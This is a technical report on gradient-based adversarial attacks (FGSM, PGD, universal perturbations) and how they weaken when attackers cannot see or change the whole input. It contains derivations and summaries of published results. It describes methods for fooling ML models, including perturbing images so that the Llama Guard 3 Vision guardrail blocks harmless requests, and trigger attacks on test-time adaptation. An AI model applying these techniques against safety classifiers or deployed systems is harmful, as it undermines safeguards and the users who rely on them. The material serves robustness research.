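# Why gradient attacks need to see and change the whole input, and what fails when attackers cannot

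## What does a gradient attack compute, and what does it take for granted?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that the model puts in a different class, often with high confidence. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech recognition, text classification, malware detection and network traffic monitoring.

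The standard way to find such an alteration is to compute it from the model's gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. Researchers first studied these gradient attacks systematically on images. An image file is static, so the attacker can study all of it for as long as they like and then change any pixel. An attacker does not have that kind of access to a phone call in progress or a live sensor feed. Whether a gradient attack still works there depends on what access each step of the calculation needs.

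### Inputs, losses and budgets

A model's input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, audio samples, or entries in a table. Each number is a coordinate, and x stands for the whole list. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, and the model receives x + δ.

The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on input x when the right answer is y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. To do this efficiently, the attacker uses the input gradient g, which lists the slope of the loss along each coordinate of x. If the slope for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

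Some limit on δ is necessary, since otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and call it a success. The limit is the budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of δ. Three measures, or norms, are common:

- The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. For an image, a budget of ε means that no pixel moves by more than ε.
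- The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The sum-of-absolute-values norm (ℓ1) adds up the sizes of all the changes.

For instance, the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1) has size 0.1 in the maximum norm, 0.2 in the Euclidean norm and 0.4 in the sum norm.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated the attacker's problem in the form most later work uses. The attacker searches a set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). In practice, S is nearly always a ball containing every δ whose norm is at most ε. This limits how much the coordinates change, but the attacker may change any of them.

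### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a neural network, finding the best δ exactly is usually out of reach. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got around this by treating the loss as if it were a straight line near x. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum large. Under the maximum norm each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The best choice is therefore +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative:

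δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. According to the line approximation, it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal. Even so, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong.

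Suppose a model computes a score from four input coordinates with weights (3, −2, 1, 4) and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 0.8, so the model answers "yes", which we assume is correct. The attacker wants the score below zero and may move each coordinate by at most 0.1.

FGSM lowers the coordinates with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the decision flips. The largest weight accounts for only 0.4 of that fall, and the other three together account for 0.6.

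Of the sixteen ways to choose plus or minus 0.1 for four coordinates, only the one above takes the score below zero. An attacker who picked signs at random would, on average, leave the score unchanged. In adversarial noise the contributions of the coordinates add up, whereas in random noise they would cancel. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, call this adding up the "brand mark" of adversarial noise.

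Their paper also gives the general rule that, to first order, the best perturbation raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient, a second norm paired with the one in the budget. For a maximum-norm budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, as above. For a Euclidean budget, it is the gradient's Euclidean length, and the attacker moves along the gradient. For a sum budget, it is the largest absolute slope, and the attacker changes only that coordinate. On the four-weight model, budgets of comparable size (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively) lower the score by 1.0, about 1.1 and 1.6. The last attack changes only one coordinate, but the attacker has to compare all four slopes to find it and be able to change whichever one it is.

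Real inputs have thousands of coordinates, so the small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that if n weights have an average size of m, changing each coordinate by ε can move the score by εmn. A change too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore change the output a lot. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the growth is slower than this in a typical network, because its weights start out smaller when there are more inputs. The vulnerability of an untrained network therefore grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. In experiments, they found the same dependence after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the gradients small) weakened and eventually removed it.

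### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The straight-line approximation gets worse as δ grows, because the slopes at x + δ are no longer the slopes at x. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one. For a maximum-norm budget and a step size α, the procedure is:

```
start with δ = 0, or with a random δ inside the budget
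repeat T times:
   1. g = input gradient of L at x + δ    <-- READS THE FULL INPUT
   2. δ = δ + α · sign(g)                 <-- WRITES EVERY COORDINATE
   3. δ = δ, with each entry clipped to between −ε and +ε
give x + δ to the model
```

Line 3, the projection, replaces any perturbation that exceeds the budget with the nearest one that fits. On the four-weight model with a step of 0.04, the change to the first coordinate would be −0.04 after one step, −0.08 after two and −0.12 after three, which the projection would clip to −0.10. Because the slopes of a linear model never change, PGD reaches the same answer as FGSM here, but in more steps.

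PGD's extra steps can make it much stronger than FGSM against a neural network, so testing with FGSM alone can badly overstate a model's robustness. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested an MNIST model that they had trained to resist Euclidean attacks. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, the model classified 68.3% of the digits correctly under FGSM but only 0.4% under PGD.

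The same paper lists the steps and projections for the other two norms, which leave line 1 unchanged. With a Euclidean budget, line 2 moves along the gradient and line 3 shrinks δ to the permitted length. With a sum budget, the standard step changes only the coordinate with the largest slope, which is slow, so Maini and colleagues changed 5 to 20 coordinates at each step, choosing the number at random.

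Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used two small image datasets, and the conjecture concerns attackers who can run the PGD loop exactly as written.

The loop requires the attacker to have all of x at every pass through line 1, including the parts that the model will receive last. Line 2 can change any coordinate, even one that an earlier pass has already set. The attacker does all of this on their own copy, and the model receives nothing until the loop has finished. This is an offline attack, meaning that the attacker has the complete input before changing any of it.

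### Four kinds of access

The loop draws on four kinds of access, which discussions of attackers often run together.

| Access | What the attacker has | Where PGD uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model's structure and weights | Line 1, to compute slopes |
| Observation | The values in the input | Line 1, as the point where the slopes apply |
| Control | The ability to change coordinates | Lines 2 and 3, and the final delivery |
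| Time | Enough of it to finish before the model acts | The T repetitions |

White-box, the usual label for a strong attacker, describes only what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, defines it as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The guide treats the attacker's capabilities separately and notes that direct access to the input's features is a "common, often implicit, assumption" in the field. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its official taxonomy of attacks. It defines white-box as full knowledge of the machine learning system and lists six capabilities separately, including control over the test data but not the ability to see the input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025)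 uses slightly different categories: knowledge, constraints and computational effort. Computational effort is close to time, but no category covers the ability to see the input.

The omission is understandable because anyone running an attack on a benchmark has the whole test set on disk, and so doesn't need to ask whether the attacker can see the input.

Outside benchmarks, an attacker can have full knowledge of a model but little control over its input, or the reverse. *INTARG* (2026) attacks systems that forecast from live data. Its white-box attacker has complete knowledge but can perturb only a fraction of the time steps and has to choose which. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) has two attackers. One knows nothing of the detector's weights or training data and can only query it for a score, but can edit a program file without time pressure as long as the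 file still runs. The other is white-box and uses PGD to change the numbers that the detector computes from a file. According to the paper, earlier white-box attacks on malware detectors changed the file itself. Those attackers had the same knowledge as this one but a very different kind of control.

Computation time is a separate constraint from access to the input. FGSM takes a single step but still needs a gradient, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) treats the backward pass that produces it as a bottleneck. The paper proposes predicting the gradient from the network's internal state after an ordinary forward pass. This saves computation but doesn't help an attacker who is missing part of the input, since the forward pass needs the input too.

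Researchers sometimes state these assumptions explicitly. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied neural networks that detect intrusions in network traffic. They grant the attacker full knowledge of the model and, separately, access to the feature space and the ability to manipulate the features. They call this setup intentionally generous, because outsiders can neither inspect nor query a real detector of this kind. The setup makes sense for testing a defence, because a model that withstands such a strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones, but it makes the results a poor guide to what a real attacker could do.

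### A claim to test

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) states that FGSM and related methods "require full observation and the freedom of changing any point" of the original sample. They therefore don't suit the paper's setting, an attack on live speech, where the attacker has heard only the past audio and can add noise only to future audio.

Seven years later, the standard set-up still includes both conditions. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, adopt the "established white-box threat model", in which the attacker knows the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients. The attacker can change every coordinate of the input as long as δ stays within the norm budget. The threat model doesn't mention whether the attacker sees the input, but their PGD attack needs x because it computes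 the gradient at x + δ at each of its 20 steps. They also rank training examples by how easily an attack should succeed, using the same calculation as in the four-weight model, which is the margin of the correct answer minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The formulas stay the same even for data that arrives in sequence. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time series, uses FGSM and its iterative version as baselines, and x in both formulas is the complete series.

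The statement by Gong and colleagues therefore describes the published algorithms accurately. The word "require" is harder to judge. It could mean that an attacker who lacks one of the two conditions has no gradient to compute, or only that the attack gets weaker. The small examples above give some reason to doubt that both conditions are required. In the four-weight model, the slopes are the weights whatever the input, so an attacker who knew the weights could choose all four signs without seeing x. With a sum budget, changing one coordinate was enough to flip the decision. Choosing the signs without seeing x is harder in a neural network, because its slopes change from one input to the next.

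## Why does the attacker need to see the whole input?

A neural network's slope along each input coordinate usually depends on the values of the other coordinates. An attacker who has seen 99% of an input may therefore be unable to compute any slope exactly, even along the coordinates they have seen.

### One missing value can affect every slope

Most neural networks consist of many simple units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with three inputs might have the total 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. The slopes of its output with respect to the three inputs are 2, −1 and 1 when the total is positive, and all zero when the total is negative, because the output then stays at zero. If the attacker knows that x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6 but hasn't seen x₃, the total is x₃ − 0.2, and the attacker can't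 tell whether the slopes are 2, −1 and 1 or all zero.

The problem is worse if the model has a second unit with the opposite weights, −2, 1 and −1, and its score is the sum of the two outputs. If x₃ is 0.5, the first unit is active and the slopes are 2, −1 and 1. If x₃ is 0.1, the second unit is active and the slopes are −2, 1 and −1. The missing value x₃ determines the sign of every slope, including those for the two coordinates the attacker has seen. An attacker who guesses the signs wrong will push all three coordinates the wrong way and make the model more accurate.

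Backpropagation starts with a forward pass, which needs a number for every coordinate of the input. If one is missing, the gradient is a function of the missing value rather than a list of numbers whose signs the attacker can take. In a network with thousands of units, though, that one value may not change the state of most units, so a gradient computed from a guess can be mostly right. How much the attack loses depends on how much the gradient varies across the values the missing part could take.

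A linear model's gradients are the same for every input, so an attacker could lower the four-weight model's score without seeing the input. But lowering the score causes an error only when the right answer is "yes". When it is "no", the attacker has to raise the score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that when two classes are equally common, an attacker can fool a linear classifier on every input with a single vector by choosing whether to add or subtract it, but on only half the inputs by always adding it. So the attacker still needs to know the input's class, unless they want the same answer every time, such as "harmless".

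Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for much of this to apply to them too. They argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the input it is added to, and that this is why a perturbation made for one input often works on another.

### What an observation is worth

Some attackers see only part of the input. The following derivation, which is original to this report, quantifies how much seeing that part helps them.

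Let o be the observation, the part of the input that the attacker has seen when choosing δ. Many complete inputs fit the same observation, and each has its own gradient. Write E[g | o] for the average of those gradients, weighted by how likely each input is. The attacker has to use the same δ for all of these inputs because they look identical from where the attacker stands. To first order, the expected rise in the loss is therefore

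E[g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ | o] = E[g₁ | o] · δ₁ + … + E[gₙ | o] · δₙ.

This is the sum that FGSM maximizes, with expected slopes in place of the actual ones. Under a maximum-norm budget the best choice is ε · sign(E[g | o]), and under any of the usual budgets the best gain is ε times the dual norm of E[g | o]. Averaging over everything that the attacker might happen to see gives

value of observing o = ε · E[ ‖E[g | o]‖* ],

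where ‖·‖* is the dual norm. With full sight, E[g | o] is simply g, and the value is ε · E[‖g‖*].

An attacker who sees only part of the input can never do better than one who sees all of it, because Jensen's inequality implies that the norm of an average gradient is never larger than the average of the gradients' norms. The norm of the average can be smaller because slopes with opposite signs cancel. If a slope is 3 for half of the possible inputs and −3 for the other half, its average size is 3 but its average is 0, so an attacker who cannot tell the two halves apart can do nothing useful with that coordinate. By the same argument, seeing more of the input never makes the attack weaker.

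Under a maximum-norm budget, only uncertainty about a slope's sign reduces the attacker's gain. If the attacker knows that a slope is positive, the best move is +ε whether the slope is 1 or 5. If the slope always has the same size and the attacker predicts its sign correctly 75% of the time, they keep half of the gain from that coordinate on average, because the 25% of moves that go the wrong way cancel the gain from another 25%. If they are right only 50% of the time, their average gain is zero.

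The formula assumes that the perturbation is small, that the attacker can change every coordinate, and that they know how the missing values are distributed. It also measures the average rise in the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always change the model's answer.

Suppose the model's score is x₁x₂, where each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker wants to lower the score and can move each coordinate by at most ε. The attacker therefore maximizes the loss −x₁x₂, whose slope is −x₂ along the first coordinate and −x₁ along the second.

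| What the attacker sees | Expected slopes | First-order gain | First-order gain for ε = 0.1 | Best exact gain for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| x₁ only | (0, −x₁) | ε | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (−x₂, −x₁) | 2ε | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The blind attacker gains nothing to first order, even with perfect knowledge of the model. An attacker who sees only x₁ can get half of the full gain by changing x₂, but would have to see x₂ to change x₁ in the right direction. An attacker can therefore benefit from seeing one coordinate and changing another, which matters for attacks on live streams.

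The last column of the table gives the best average result without the straight-line approximation. Even the blind attacker can make a small gain by raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1. The new score is x₁x₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.01. The two middle terms average to zero, but the −0.01 is there for every input. It comes from the curvature of the loss, which the first-order formula ignores.

### Universal perturbations

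An attacker who sees none of the input has to choose one perturbation in advance and add it to every input. This is called a universal perturbation, and later work on live speech uses it as a baseline. The formula gives it a first-order gain of ε times the dual norm of E[g], the gradient averaged over all inputs. If the gradients at different inputs were unrelated, that average would be close to zero, and a universal perturbation would do little better than random noise.

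*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that it does far better. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If adding v already changes the model's label for an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image plus v across the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the model's answer changes), adds this change to v, and projects v back into the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v fools the model on a large enough share of the images.

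They built each perturbation from 10,000 photos in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. A perturbation built for the network GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

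On CaffeNet, another image classifier, a universal perturbation with a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, changed 85% of the labels. Random noise of the same size changed only 10%. Neither was tailored to the individual image, so the difference comes from knowing the model and having sample images from which to compute the perturbation.

To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the smallest adversarial perturbations for many images. Each perturbation is at right angles to the decision boundary, so its direction is the boundary's normal near that image. Most of these normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space, whereas unrelated normals would have spread evenly over all the dimensions. A random vector from the 100 strongest directions of this subspace changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared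 with 10% for an ordinary random vector.

That supports the explanation but doesn't account for the difference between 38% and 85%, and the argument is also incomplete. Normals that lie in the same small subspace can still point in opposite directions, as they do for the two classes of a linear classifier, and opposite normals cancel in the average. The same group's 2017 analysis addresses this problem. It proves that if the boundary is flat near each image and the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a direction in which a step of length proportional to √m fools the model on most inputs, provided that the attacker may choose its sign. Random noise needs a length proportional to √d, where d is the number of coordinates. But m is fairly large for deep networks, so the bound is too weak to explain perturbations as small as the ones the group had found.

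Curvature can also make a universal perturbation work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary bends towards the image along directions shared between images, and they found such directions in deep networks. Here the perturbation is a single fixed vector, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a sign. The blind attacker's 0.01 in the x₁ · x₂ example arises in a similar way, because the curvature is the same for every input even though the slopes average out to zero.

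*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still gives the subspace explanation in its review of the theory. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 small photos and, for each, searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. Since each image has so many short routes across the boundary, it is less surprising that one perturbation can work on many images. But the study didn't test whether different images share these directions, as a universal perturbation requires.

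Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary of a normally trained network bends away from the image on average, though it curved both ways at every point they measured. This is consistent with the 2017 result, which requires only that the boundary bend toward the image along some shared directions.

With 1,000 classes, an attacker can also avoid the two-class limit, where a fixed vector works on at most half of the inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their perturbations sent most images to a few "dominant" labels. A vector that pushes every image towards one label is wasted only on the images that already have that label, which are about one in a thousand here instead of half.

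Later methods search more directly for the δ that maximizes the loss averaged over the sample images, using the same steps and projections as PGD. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the model's weights and the sample images slightly to lower the loss before each update of δ, so that δ can't rely on quirks of particular weights or images. With the budget of 10 out of 255, its perturbations changed an average of 95.9% of the labels across five classic image networks, compared with 82.5% for the original algorithm.

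Zhang and colleagues also recall an earlier finding that may explain such high rates. When a universal perturbation is added to a photo, it dominates the network's prediction, and the photo itself behaves somewhat like background noise. If so, the attacker has little need to see the photo.

However, an attacker can disrupt a model's output more easily than control it. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested universal image perturbations on four open models that accept images and text. The perturbations disturbed the output in 66.4% of 6,615 comparisons, but the attacker's chosen content appeared in only 0.76%. A blind attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success.

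### Blind and sighted attacks with the same budget

High fooling rates show that a blind attack can work, but not how much better it would do if the attacker could see the input. Measuring that difference requires running both kinds of attack on the same model with the same budget. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) does this for decoders, which recover a message from a noisy radio signal. A blind attacker is also realistic in this setting, because tailoring interference to a signal would require knowing the signal as the receiver gets it, noise included.

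Each perturbation was at most a thousandth of the length of the received signal. The table shows how often CrossMPT, a neural decoder, got at least one bit wrong in a 49-bit block (a frame). A higher signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, means a cleaner channel.

| Attack | Sees the signal? | Frames per error at 4 dB | Frames per error at 6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89 | 50,000 |
| Random noise | No | 77 | 9,800 |
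| Universal, from averaged gradients | No | 40 | 640 |
| Universal, from the main gradient direction | No | 35 | 340 |
| One gradient step per signal | Yes | 29 | 170 |
| PGD with 20 steps per signal | Yes | 10 | 26 |

The better of the two universal attacks uses the direction in which the squared slope is largest on average. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. On the clean channel, this attack caused about 29 times as many errors as random noise. An attacker who saw the signal and took one gradient step caused twice as many errors as the universal attack, and one who took 20 steps caused 13 times as many. On the noisier channel, these factors were only 1.2 and 3.5.

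The one-step attack is the fairest test of the first-order formula, and observing the signal helped it surprisingly little. Observation helped PGD much more, since PGD uses the signal again at every step to follow the slopes as they change. The formula doesn't capture this because it covers only a single step. For the clean channel, the exact ratios between attack and no attack are somewhat uncertain, since one error in 50,000 frames is only about 20 errors in the million frames tested.

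### When other people supply the rest of the input

In many systems, the attacker supplies one part of the input and other people supply the rest. The attacker knows only their own part, so o is that part, and E[g | o] is the gradient averaged over whatever the others might send. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but the attacker can estimate it by collecting or inventing K examples of the missing part and computing the gradient with each one in place. The attacker then uses the average of these K gradients in line 1 of the PGD loop and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

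*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 study of attacks on models that take pictures and text, explains a related case, in which the gradient varies with how the attacker crops an image. The paper splits each gradient into a component shared by all crops and a remainder specific to each crop. Adding up K gradients makes the shared component K times as large, while the remainders partly cancel and grow more slowly. Averaging does not remove any correlation between the remainders, so each additional crop helps less. In the paper's experiments, 10 crops gave a clear improvement, and 100 added a little more.

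Averaging gradients over a few samples can mislead a blind attacker. In the x₁ · x₂ example, the true average gradient for such an attacker is zero. But in a sample of ten inputs, the positive and negative slopes usually don't balance exactly, and the sign step turns even a tiny imbalance into a full-size change. The attack will seem to work on those ten inputs, with an average first-order gain of about 0.49ε, a quarter of the gain with full sight, but it gains nothing on new inputs. Lei and colleagues prove that the average loss over N samples approaches the true average as N grows, with an error proportional to 1/√N, but their guarantee applies to a perturbation fixed in advance, not one tuned on the same samples.

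#### An image with an unknown prompt

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in multimodal guardrails, models that screen a user's picture and text together and block requests they classify as unsafe. The attacker tries to cause false alarms by publishing harmless pictures with small perturbations, so that the guardrail blocks other people's ordinary requests when they use those pictures. The attacker knows the guardrail's weights and controls every pixel, but doesn't know what text will accompany the picture.

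The standard approach averaged the loss over a set of sample prompts. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, a widely used guardrail, with each pixel changed by at most 16 out of 255, this attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on the prompts used to compute it. The success rate fell to 68.7% on new requests written to suit each picture, and to 62.1% on generic questions such as what the picture shows. The drop of about 28 points on the realistic requests is a good measure of the problem described above.

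Shi and colleagues improved on this by changing what the attacker optimizes. A guardrail of this kind first passes the picture through an image encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers that summarize its content. Because the encoder doesn't receive the text, an attacker who targets its output can compute every slope exactly without knowing anything about the prompt. The new method pushes the harmless picture's summary towards those of varied unsafe pictures, and keeps the averaged loss over sample prompts as a check that the guardrail's decision changes.

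| Method, tested on Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts used in the attack | New, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over sample prompts | 96.5% | 68.7% |
| Matching one unsafe picture (better of two methods) | Not applicable | 62.2% |
| Both ideas, with many unsafe pictures | 98.9% | 82.8% |

The new method's success rate on realistic prompts ranged from 75.6% to 85.9% across the four guardrails in the study. The rate stopped rising at about 10 sample prompts, which serve as guesses about the missing text, but it kept rising with the number of unsafe pictures, from 38% with one to 85% with a hundred. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from the part of the model that doesn't process the text.

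The perturbed pictures also raised a false alarm 75% of the time when there was no text, so the unseen part of the input mattered less here than the attacker might have feared. However, the test used ten artificial but realistic requests for each picture, and real users may write things that neither the attacker nor the researchers thought of.

#### Unseen inputs in the same batch

The missing part can also be other users' entire inputs. This happens in test-time adaptation, where a model keeps adjusting its weights after deployment to cope with changes such as a new camera or bad weather. The model learns from each batch of inputs as a whole, so one user's input affects the answers other users receive.

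Much of this influence passes through batch normalisation, a common step inside neural networks. It takes an internal value for each input, subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains three inputs, and the internal values are 1 for the victim's input, 0 for the attacker's and 0.5 for a stranger's. If the attacker raises their own value by 0.01, the victim's normalised value rises by about 0.004. If the stranger's value is 2 instead, the same change lowers the victim's normalised value by about 0.004. So even the sign of the attacker's slope depends on the stranger's input, which the attacker has never seen.

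*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack designed for these conditions. The attacker has the original model's weights but doesn't know how the service adapts them, and can't see or change other users' inputs. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any input that carries a certain mark, called the trigger, and to treat other inputs normally. The trigger gets into the victims' inputs outside the service, for example as a sticker on an object that their cameras photograph.

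Since the attacker can't see a real batch, they optimize the perturbations on simulated ones. At each step, the attack splits the attacker's own data at random, and in random proportions, into stand-ins for the victims, stand-ins for the other users, and inputs that carry the perturbations. It averages the gradients over several such batches before updating the perturbations, so that they work for many possible mixtures.

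Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on three sets of deliberately degraded images, with two triggers and five methods of adaptation. Under attack, the model gave the chosen label to between 67% and 97% of the inputs with the trigger, compared with less than 4% without the attack. Two earlier attacks, which also did not use other users' data, succeeded on less than 9% in their original form on the smallest dataset. When adapted to the new scheme of imitation batches, they succeeded on between 23% and 63%.

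The improvement in the earlier attacks suggests that rehearsing on random batches helps, but rehearsal can't explain all of it. The original versions were designed to redirect whole classes of images and ignored the trigger, so the adaptation also gave them a more suitable goal. The results show that imitation batches can be good enough for a successful attack, but not how much an attacker would gain from seeing the real ones, because the main comparison didn't include an attacker who could see them.

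## How much does an attack lose when only some coordinates can be changed?

Some attackers can see the whole input but change only part of it. Someone who has tampered with one of a machine's fifty sensors may be able to read the other forty-nine but not alter them. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a wall changes only the part of a camera's picture where the pattern appears.

Attackers who can change only some coordinates can still compute the gradient, because computing it requires knowing the coordinates' values, not changing them. They lose only the gain from the coordinates they can't change. How much they lose depends on how many coordinates they control, which ones, and how far each can move.

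### Running PGD with a mask

The mask is the set of coordinates the attacker controls. To run PGD with a mask, the attacker leaves line 1 of the loop unchanged, applies line 2 only to the coordinates in the mask, and keeps the rest of δ at zero. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) writes out this version, calls it subspace-constrained PGD, and uses it to test whether someone who can manipulate only certain features can change a model's decision.

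To first order, the gain is still ε times the dual norm of the slopes, taken over only the slopes inside the mask. If the attacker also cannot see part of the input, the expected slopes from the previous section replace the actual ones.

The four-weight model from earlier has weights (3, −2, 1, 4) and a score of 0.8. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who controls only coordinates 1 and 3 can lower the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, which isn't enough to change the model's decision.

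| Coordinates controlled | Fall in the score with a budget of 0.1 | Budget needed to flip the decision |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 4 (the best pair) | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 3 (the worst pair) | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The fall averages 0.5 over the six possible pairs, half of what full control gives. No attack limited to one pair succeeds with a budget of 0.1, but all six would succeed with a budget of 0.27 if the coordinates could take any value.

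Pixel values, though, are limited to a fixed range. Suppose each coordinate of the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4) must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker who controls coordinates 1 and 3 can lower both to 0, which is just enough to bring the score to zero. An attacker who controls coordinates 2 and 3 can raise coordinate 2 from 0.8 to 1 and lower coordinate 3 from 0.2 to 0. This reduces the score by 0.6 and leaves it at 0.2, and a larger budget can't reduce it further.

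### How the required budget grows

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, turned this kind of calculation into a general rule for the family of p-norms. The p-norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. The sum norm has p = 1, the Euclidean norm has p = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as p goes to infinity. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the dual of the maximum norm is the sum norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

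Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b, and let w_S be the list of weights inside the mask. A perturbation δ that stays inside the mask changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ over the mask. By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most ‖w_S‖_q times ‖δ‖_p, and the attacker can always find a δ that reaches this limit. Since the attacker has to cancel the whole score to get to the decision boundary, the smallest budget that works is

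ε_min = |w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖_q.

This is the coordinate version of the paper's Lemma 6.3, which also covers attackers who control certain combinations of coordinates instead of individual ones. The mask appears only in the denominator. If the attacker can change only coordinates 1 and 3 and has a maximum-norm budget, the formula gives 0.8 / (3 + 1) = 0.2, as in the table.

Now suppose that the mask is a random choice of d coordinates out of n. Each weight has a chance of d/n of being in the mask, so the sum of |wᵢ|^q over the mask is, on average, d/n times the sum over all the weights. Taking the q-th root gives

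‖w_S‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q.

If this holds, the attacker's success depends on the budget and the size of the mask only through the single number ε · (d/n)^(1/q).

The formula for the average is exact for a maximum-norm budget, where q is 1 and there is no root to take. For other norms, the paper writes it as an equality, but it is an approximation because it takes the root of the average sum instead of averaging the roots. In the four-weight model with a Euclidean budget, the formula gives 3.87 for a random pair, while the true average over the six pairs is 3.77. The difference is usually much smaller for large masks, where the sum varies less between masks.

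| Budget measured in | Half of the coordinates | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 2 times the budget | 10 times | 100 times |
| Euclidean norm | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The Euclidean figures describe much the same physical change, even though they are smaller. With 1% control, the perturbation is 10 times as long but confined to a hundredth of the coordinates, so a typical change to a single coordinate is again about 100 times as large as with full control.

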